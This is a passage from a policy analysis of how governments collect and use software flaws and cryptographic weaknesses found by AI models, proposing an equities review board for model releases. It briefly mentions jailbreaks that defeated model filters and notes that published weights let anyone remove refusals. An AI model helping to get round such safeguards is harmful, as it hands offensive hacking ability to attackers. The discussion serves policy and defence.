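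Gold Eagle relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about threats and flaws. The Act also limits federal agencies to using that information for listed purposes, such as protecting computer systems, identifying threats and flaws, and prosecuting certain crimes. Breaking into a foreign ministry's systems to read its email is not a listed purpose, but an agency might argue that spying on foreign hackers counts as identifying a threat.

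Congress had extended the Act only to 30 September 2026. The Act's limits continue to apply to information that companies shared before that date, but they cover later reports only if Congress renews the Act. The VEP would not replace these limits, because it stops covering a flaw once the vendor knows about it, even if no patch exists.

### China's two-day rule

Since September 2021, China has required a company that learns of a flaw in its product to report it within two days to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whereas the United States only invites such reports. The company must also tell the supplier if the flaw is in a component that someone else made, according to Garrigues' *China sets new rules security vulnerability network products*. Nobody may publish a flaw before the vendor has dealt with it, unless the authorities assess and approve earlier publication, according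 to the law firm Han Kun. The state may therefore know about a flaw for some time before the product's users do.

Companies also face pressure to report flaws in software they didn't make. In November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool that programs worldwide use. The researcher reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j, as coordinated disclosure requires. According to the Atlantic Council, the ministry then suspended Alibaba's cloud division from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

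Duo's *How security flaws became a national resource in China* describes how the industry ministry shares its database of reported flaws with China's national emergency response centre, which could give the centre's partners access, including organisations known for offensive hacking. Dakota Cary, who co-wrote the research behind this finding, told The Record that an American equivalent would be a law requiring every company to report its flaws to CISA, followed by an instruction to the CIA and the NSA to work with CISA on the database.

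The evidence that China's Ministry of State Security uses the reports is less direct. iTnews' *China delayed flaw notification to exploit them* says Recorded Future also found at least 267 backdated entries in the national database where the ministry had been slow to publish some serious flaws. Recorded Future took the backdating as an attempt to hide the delays. An exploit from a 2018 Chinese hacking contest was also reportedly used to spy on Uyghurs before a patch came out. Both cases predate the rule. They show that the state had a habit of exploiting flaws before they were disclosed or patched, but not that it used any particular flaw reported since 2021 for espionage. Lawfare calls the evidence strong but circumstantial, which seems fair.

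The rule also affects flaws that American models find. Suppose Mythos finds a flaw in a Chinese manufacturer's router, and Anthropic reports it privately to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must tell the ministry within two days but may need weeks to write a patch. Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from using its models, but its disclosure policy has no special rule for reporting flaws to them. If Anthropic didn't report the flaw, the router's owners, many of them outside China, would remain exposed for longer.

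### The EU's 24-hour rule

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Manufacturers file these reports on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and they go to both ENISA and a national response team. That team normally passes them to its counterparts in countries where the product is sold, but in exceptional cases it can delay doing so on security grounds.

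Most flaws a withheld model finds fall outside this duty, because it applies to manufacturers rather than to whoever discovers a flaw, and only after an attack has begun. European agencies therefore receive reports of far fewer unpatched flaws than China's industry ministry does.

| | What is reported | When | To whom | Agencies that can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | Any flaw that someone chooses to submit, especially those AI finds | No fixed time | VINCE, at Carnegie Mellon | Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage the programme; the NSA's access is unclear |
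| China | Any flaw a company learns of in its own product | Within two days | Industry ministry | The ministry and the national response centre, whose partners include hacking organisations |
| EU | Flaws that attackers are already exploiting | Early warning within 24 hours | ENISA and a national response team | ENISA and response teams in the countries concerned |

### Whether defensive reports help attackers

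Even a spy agency that wants years of quiet access can use a flaw that the vendor is about to fix, though it would not choose one. It needs the flaw to stay unpatched for only a few days to get in, and can then set up other ways to keep its access. With models, attackers can now turn a newly disclosed flaw into an exploit within minutes, which makes those few days more useful. Many reported flaws also stay open for months because maintainers have a backlog.

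An agency could benefit from seeing the reports without exploiting any of them. If the NSA saw that someone had reported a flaw it had stockpiled, it could hurry to use the flaw before it was patched, or withdraw from networks where a patch might reveal its presence.

The risk is highest in China, where reporting is compulsory even for flaws that nobody has exploited, and the reports go into a database shared with organisations that hack. EU agencies learn less from the reports they receive, because at least one attacker already knows about each flaw, but they may still hear of a flaw before a patch exists. In 2023, dozens of security specialists signed an open letter asking the EU to ban agencies from using the reports for surveillance or attacks.

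There is no public evidence that American agencies have used Gold Eagle in this way, though the programme is less than five months old and misuse would be secret. The NSA also needs Gold Eagle less than most agencies would, because it can run Mythos itself. Companies may still stay away if they merely suspect misuse. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said that firms might hesitate to tell the government about a flaw that has no fix, although his main worry was legal liability. The NSA would therefore lose little from a clear ban on offensive use, and the ban could bring in more reports.

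Other safeguards deal with theft and delay. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris advises any central collector of unpatched flaws to strictly limit access and plan for a break-in. A finder can also tell the vendor first, so that a patch may be under way before any agency sees the report. This works well for Microsoft or Mozilla, which have staff to write the patch, but much less well for a volunteer with hundreds of reports waiting.

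Volunteer maintainers are starting to get some help. In June about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, backed Akrites, a shared response team that the Linux Foundation set up for important open-source projects. Anthropic offers maintainers free scans and free use of its models. Moussouris wants governments to fund maintainers directly and to require companies that profit from open-source code to contribute. An agency that has seen the report of a flaw can't use it against anyone who has installed the patch, so money for maintainers may protect users more than another rule about who can read the database.

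## Which disclosure precedents fit a model

A vendor can fix a software flaw once a researcher reveals it, but no single patch can protect against the release of a model that finds flaws, because the release doesn't reveal any particular flaw.

Rules written for other kinds of dangerous knowledge may still suit a model. Four tests help to judge them:

- Repair: can someone fix the harm once the knowledge is out, and how fast?
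- Rediscovery: will others soon find the same thing?
- Reversal: can whoever released it take it back?
- Self-interest: does whoever decides gain from secrecy?

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), through which the US government decides whether to disclose software flaws it has found, depends on vendors being able to patch the flaws it discloses. Its weak point is that the NSA takes part in these decisions and has an interest in keeping some flaws secret for its own use.

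With a model, maintainers have to fix flaws one at a time, and they already have a long backlog. Rediscovery takes months. A developer can withdraw hosted access but not published weights. Spy agencies benefit while few others have the model, and developers benefit mostly from selling it.

The VEP's main choice, whether to tell the vendor about a flaw or keep it secret, is also too narrow for a model, because somebody has to decide who may use the model, with which filters and from what date.

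### The NSA and academic cryptographers

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work on codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. A team at MIT followed in 1977 with RSA, a practical system that still protects much of the internet. The NSA worried that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break.

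In July 1977 an NSA employee warned the professional society behind a cryptography conference that presenting papers there could break arms export law. The conference went ahead. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, that it would not fund the cryptographic part of his proposal because the NSA wanted to pay for it. Adleman objected because he feared that the agency would then control the results.

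The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted a compromise. A group of academics met with the agency and recommended in 1981 that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. Authors could ignore the agency's advice. Many researchers took part, and the NSA seldom asked for changes.

In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on new ciphers. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But a reviewer gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

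The length of secrecy in this field varied a lot. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, devised what amounts to RSA in 1973, four years before the MIT team did. IBM researchers found a powerful way to attack ciphers in 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics did not publish the method until about 1990.

The 1981 arrangement for voluntary NSA review of cryptography papers did little harm, mainly because the agency had to persuade authors and rarely tried to stop them. But the NSA benefited when other people's codes were weak, and no neutral body could overrule its advice. Voluntary review of AI models, as under Executive Order 14409, has the same weaknesses. It also gives the government more leverage, because only a few companies can release a leading model and they all need the government's goodwill, whereas thousands of professors could post a paper.

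### Invention secrecy orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office shows sensitive patent applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An inventor who disobeys can go to prison for up to two years.

A patent secrecy order lasts one year, but the agency can renew it repeatedly. Around 6,000 orders were in force in 2022, many of them old. Inventors can appeal to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation, but they must prove their losses.

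In 1978 the office issued an order on a cipher device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and another on a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and three other inventors had developed in Seattle. Both orders drew protests in the press, and the government withdrew them within months. Davida later served on the group that proposed voluntary review and dissented from its report.

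The Act handles rediscovery poorly, because an order binds one inventor but cannot stop somebody in another country from inventing and publishing the same thing. The agency that asks for an order may also want to use the invention, which would give it a conflict of interest. And the Act would miss most models, because its process starts with a patent application and a developer can protect weights by keeping them secret.

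Two of its features are still worth copying: the order ends unless somebody renews it, and the owner can claim compensation. But one year is far too long for a model that others will match in months, and the thousands of renewed orders suggest that an expiry date does little to limit secrecy when the agency that wants it can extend the order alone.

### The H5N1 flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, separately produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Fouchier's team submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's team submitted one to *Nature*.

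In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The government wanted to give those details to scientists with a legitimate need, such as people watching for dangerous mutations in Asian poultry. Nobody found a workable way to do it, because officials could not easily decide who qualified and a paper that hundreds of laboratories held would soon leak.

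In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication after a delay. In March the American panel looked at revised papers and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

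The case resembles publishing a model's weights because nobody could withdraw a published paper, vaccines would take months to repair the harm, and two teams had reached similar results at about the same time. The panel had less of a conflict of interest than the NSA, since its members were mostly scientists from outside government who gained little from secrecy.

A hosted model avoids the problem the panel could not solve, because approved users never receive a copy. Limiting access is therefore far more practical than it is for a flu paper. Once a developer has published the weights, however, limiting access is no easier than for the paper.

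| | Repair | Rediscovery | Reversal | Does the decider gain from secrecy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw under the VEP | Usually, with one patch | 5.7% a year in RAND's data, probably faster now | No, but the patch limits the harm | The NSA does |
| Cryptography papers | Over years, by replacing ciphers | 4 and about 16 years in two known cases | No | The NSA does |
| Secret inventions | Varies | Mostly unknown | No | The agency often does |
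| H5N1 papers | Slowly, with vaccines | Two teams within months | No | The panel did not |
| Hosted model | Flaw by flaw | 4 to 7 months for an open-weight equivalent | Yes, except for what users learned | Agencies do, developers usually don't |
| Published weights | Flaw by flaw | 4 to 7 months | No | Agencies do, developers usually don't |

### HAWK, a weakness in something nobody used

A model can also find weaknesses in mathematics, which no vendor owns. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message or software update comes from the stated sender. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break the signatures in use today.

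Experts had examined HAWK for two years when Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the scheme's key strength. Halving 128 bits of strength reduces the work of breaking a scheme from about 2^128 steps, more than all the world's computers could perform, to about 2^64, which a state could manage.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to the news site PostQuantum.com. Nobody had deployed the scheme, so no users had to replace it. Anthropic gained from the publicity, and a weak candidate left the standards process before banks and phone makers adopted it. Full publication was clearly right, and the company could publish the result while withholding the model that found it.

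### The weaknesses disclosed in December

Later in 2026, models found weaknesses in cryptography that people do use. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes private talks with the Trump administration that had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

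The NSA asked for a pause in AI cryptography research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who said all three companies had stopped this research, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei was less sure that all of them had. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates with it.

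Some other companies learned of the matter next, including Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic and had been briefed by early December. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who called the matter "a big deal" and advised people to assume that it affected RSA and elliptic curves, the two main kinds of public-key cryptography.

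On 2 December, the NSA publicly told operators of classified and military networks to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. In a joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office, the NSA said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies backed the call to move that day. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, who found such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

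On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. The companies withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery, and did not say whether both had found the same weakness.

A separate Anthropic result added to the confusion. On 30 November the company had published theoretical attacks on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. Zorz (2026), in *AI models found flaws in internet cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed*, explains that these attacks would need a quantum computer that doesn't exist, and cryptographers saw no practical threat. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that the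 lack of detail about the secret findings led to rumours that banks had days or weeks left. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*.

### What to hold back about broken mathematics

People can repair this kind of weakness, but slowly. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended, and the NSA's existing timetable for national security systems runs to the end of 2030. Some of the harm can't be repaired, because new cryptography doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an NSA warning that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later.

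Two companies independently found weaknesses within months, so others could soon do the same. Keeping the weaknesses secret for long is therefore unrealistic, but a short period of secrecy becomes more useful because each month lets more systems migrate. The chance of rediscovery also weakens the case for stopping research. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that China's models are only 90 days behind.

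The NSA's self-interest is harder to judge, because breaking codes is its main business. Soghoian (2026) asks in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses. If it did, an earlier warning could have spared everyone a rushed and expensive migration. Nobody without access to classified information can tell. The public warning counts in the agency's favour, since the migration will eventually make its own work harder. But the warning came after private companies had found the weaknesses, when the NSA could no longer expect to be the only one who knew.

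Soghoian also thinks the VEP probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. If so, no rule gave the Treasury or the Commerce Department a vote on what to tell the public. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptography standards, published one short statement late on 3 December. It named no algorithms.

Withholding the attack method seems right, since attackers need it and users can protect themselves without it. Whether to name the algorithm is a harder question. The name would tell rivals where to point their own models, but a company with thousands of systems needs it to decide which to replace first. The NSA's guidance also gave clues to the secret. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that it told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites widely use. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains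 a widely used cryptography library, inferred from that list that the secret finding may be an attack on common elliptic curves.

Once guidance of that kind is public, a capable adversary learns little more from the algorithm's name, but ordinary administrators who aren't told it have only rumours to go on. NIST should probably have named the algorithm the day the guidance came out.

The NSA is now considering rules that go further. According to Geo News, they could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, restrict what customers can do, and give the agency a first look at significant findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Soghoian replied that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

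Altman has a point about timing, because a company can't judge which secret government systems a publication would expose. Clearances would cause more trouble, because many cryptographers at American companies are foreigners, and some fear that the government will classify their own work so that they can no longer read it. Showing findings to the NSA alone first would also give a codebreaking agency time to use each one before anyone else could respond. NIST should get each finding at the same time as the NSA, with a fixed date for naming the algorithm.

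### An equities review for models

The government already reviews models informally. VandeHei reports that the administration has secretly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, after more NSA scrutiny than the public knew about. VandeHei doesn't name the models or the officials, but the account is consistent with the government's pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in the year. The practical choice is therefore whether to set rules for these reviews.

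A formal review could borrow the vote and the presumption of disclosure from the VEP, the expiry date from invention secrecy, and the outside members from the flu panel.

The developer would submit a model once tests showed it passed a published threshold, even if there were no plans to sell it. The December weaknesses came from unreleased models, so a review that began at release would have missed them. The submission would contain the test results, the safeguards, a list of everyone with access, including government agencies, the number of unpatched flaws the model had found, and the kind of release the developer wanted. The weights would stay with the developer because each extra copy would increase the risk of theft.

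Seven members would vote: the Commerce Department as chair, CISA, the Treasury, the Energy Department, the State Department, one member shared by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and one member from outside government with a security clearance. The NSA would run the hacking tests and give evidence. Delaying a model would take five votes.

The board would apply the four tests by asking how quickly vendors could patch the vulnerabilities the model finds, when an open-weight equivalent would likely appear, whether the developer could withdraw the release, and which agencies would use the model during a delay.

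The default should depend on whether a release can be reversed. A hosted model with working safeguards would go on sale after 30 days unless the board voted to delay it, because the developer could still switch it off. Published weights can't be recalled, so the default would be to wait until an open-weight model of similar ability already existed. This is harder on developers of open models, and on universities and small companies that can't afford hosted ones, because they would have to wait some months.

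Each 30-day delay would need a new vote and a published reason, and delays could total at most 90 days. No agency could use the model for offence during a government delay, and the NSA's inspector general could check the logs. An agency that wanted to keep a model from others would also have to give up hacking with it, which removes much of the gain from secrecy.

The procedure's main weakness is that six of the seven voters work for the president, who could tell them how to vote. To guard against this, Congress would have to put the procedure into law, publish the vote counts and let developers go to court. Defenders of the NSA would object that China observes no such rule, but the agency would lose at most 90 days with the newest model and would keep its older models and existing exploits.

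### Mythos Preview under such a review

Suppose Anthropic had submitted Mythos Preview to the board on 7 April 2026, the day it announced the model. The model wrote exploits far better than the best open-weight models did, so the board would have had good reason to review it.

Anthropic asked only to lend the model to about 50 defenders. This access is easy to reverse and speeds up repair, so it could start at once, and members would have five business days to object to later additions. If Anthropic had proposed its 70 extra organisations on 29 April, when the White House's opposition became public, they could have started on 6 May. Anthropic actually expanded access on 2 June, nearly four weeks later.

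If five members had instead voted to block the 70, the government would have had to publish a reason, and the NSA could not have used the model for offence until the delay ended. Officials who reportedly worried about having enough computing power for their own work might have reconsidered.

The longest delay the limit allowed for a public version with filters would have ended on 6 July. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, so the limit would have made no difference. It would bind only the government, so a company could still withhold its model for longer.

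The review would have made the most difference on 12 June, when the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A model board could meet within one business day, as the VEP's board does in an emergency. It would have asked whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. Anthropic's tests on weaker models suggested that it did not. Government testers could have checked this within days, but the public version was offline for 19 days.

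A request to publish the weights would have had to wait, because in July even Kimi K3 was still far behind Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

### Ball's threshold and independent verifiers

Dean Ball offered a simpler rule in May. The government would restrict a model only if it passed a threshold for finding flaws. That threshold could never be lower than the score of the world's best open-weight model, so the minimum would rise whenever a better open model appeared. A developer could also immediately release a model that improved in other ways but not at hacking.

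The floor applies the rediscovery test directly, since withholding what anyone can download makes no sense. It also works as an automatic expiry date that no agency can extend.

Tying the rule to one score has drawbacks. Woodward and Rogoyski caution that K3's overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so it has a wide margin of error. Models also differ in what they do well. K3 came closer to Mythos Preview in simulated network attacks than in writing exploits, so the floor should apply to each ability separately. The rule would also let Chinese developers, who publish the best open models, partly set the pace of American releases.

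Ball would test a model without safeguards, with only the caution it learned in training, and with outer filters added, then average the three scores. For example, a model that scored 75, 45 and 0 percent on these tests would average 40. If the threshold were 32, K3's score on the exploit-writing test ExploitBench, the model would be covered until an open model reached 40.

But an average can hide the danger. After a jailbreak like the one testers found for GPT-5.5, the score of 0 is no longer reliable. For a hosted model, a board would do better to look at the three scores separately and ask how long the filters can withstand jailbreaks. For published weights, only the score without safeguards matters, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without filters and train it to stop refusing requests.

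Ball doubts that a government agency should do all this checking. CAISI has no authorisation from Congress, and it belongs to NIST, which doesn't regulate anyone. He proposes private verifiers instead, and expects donors with no stake in the results to fund them. He discloses an affiliation with Fathom, a non-profit that has worked on bills to create such verifiers.

Independent verifiers would have little self-interest in the decision, since they would neither hack foreign networks nor sell models. But they would need protection from pressure to approve releases if developers could choose, and perhaps pay, the most lenient verifier. They also couldn't judge how a release would affect secret government systems. They fit best as testers who report to a board, alongside the NSA.

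### The MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals

Two proposals in Congress would give the decision to civilian officials. The AI policy publication Transformer described both in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Neither had become law by 4 December.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so a regulator that did nothing would keep the model off the market. The proposal here for hosted models has the opposite default. Requiring approval makes sense for published weights, but for a hosted model it would let an understaffed or reluctant regulator prolong the government's own head start unless the law set a deadline and limited what agencies could do with the model in the meantime.

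The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could learn of findings like the December weaknesses while a model was still in testing, which a rule about release can't ensure. They would also see unpatched flaws, so it would matter a great deal whether they could pass these to the NSA's hackers.

The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give a company its own reason to delay a risky release. But a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital intends the result, so this provision might not cover the harm that most worries people about Mythos. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and at the recent pace open-weight models could catch up with the best closed ones at least twice in that time.
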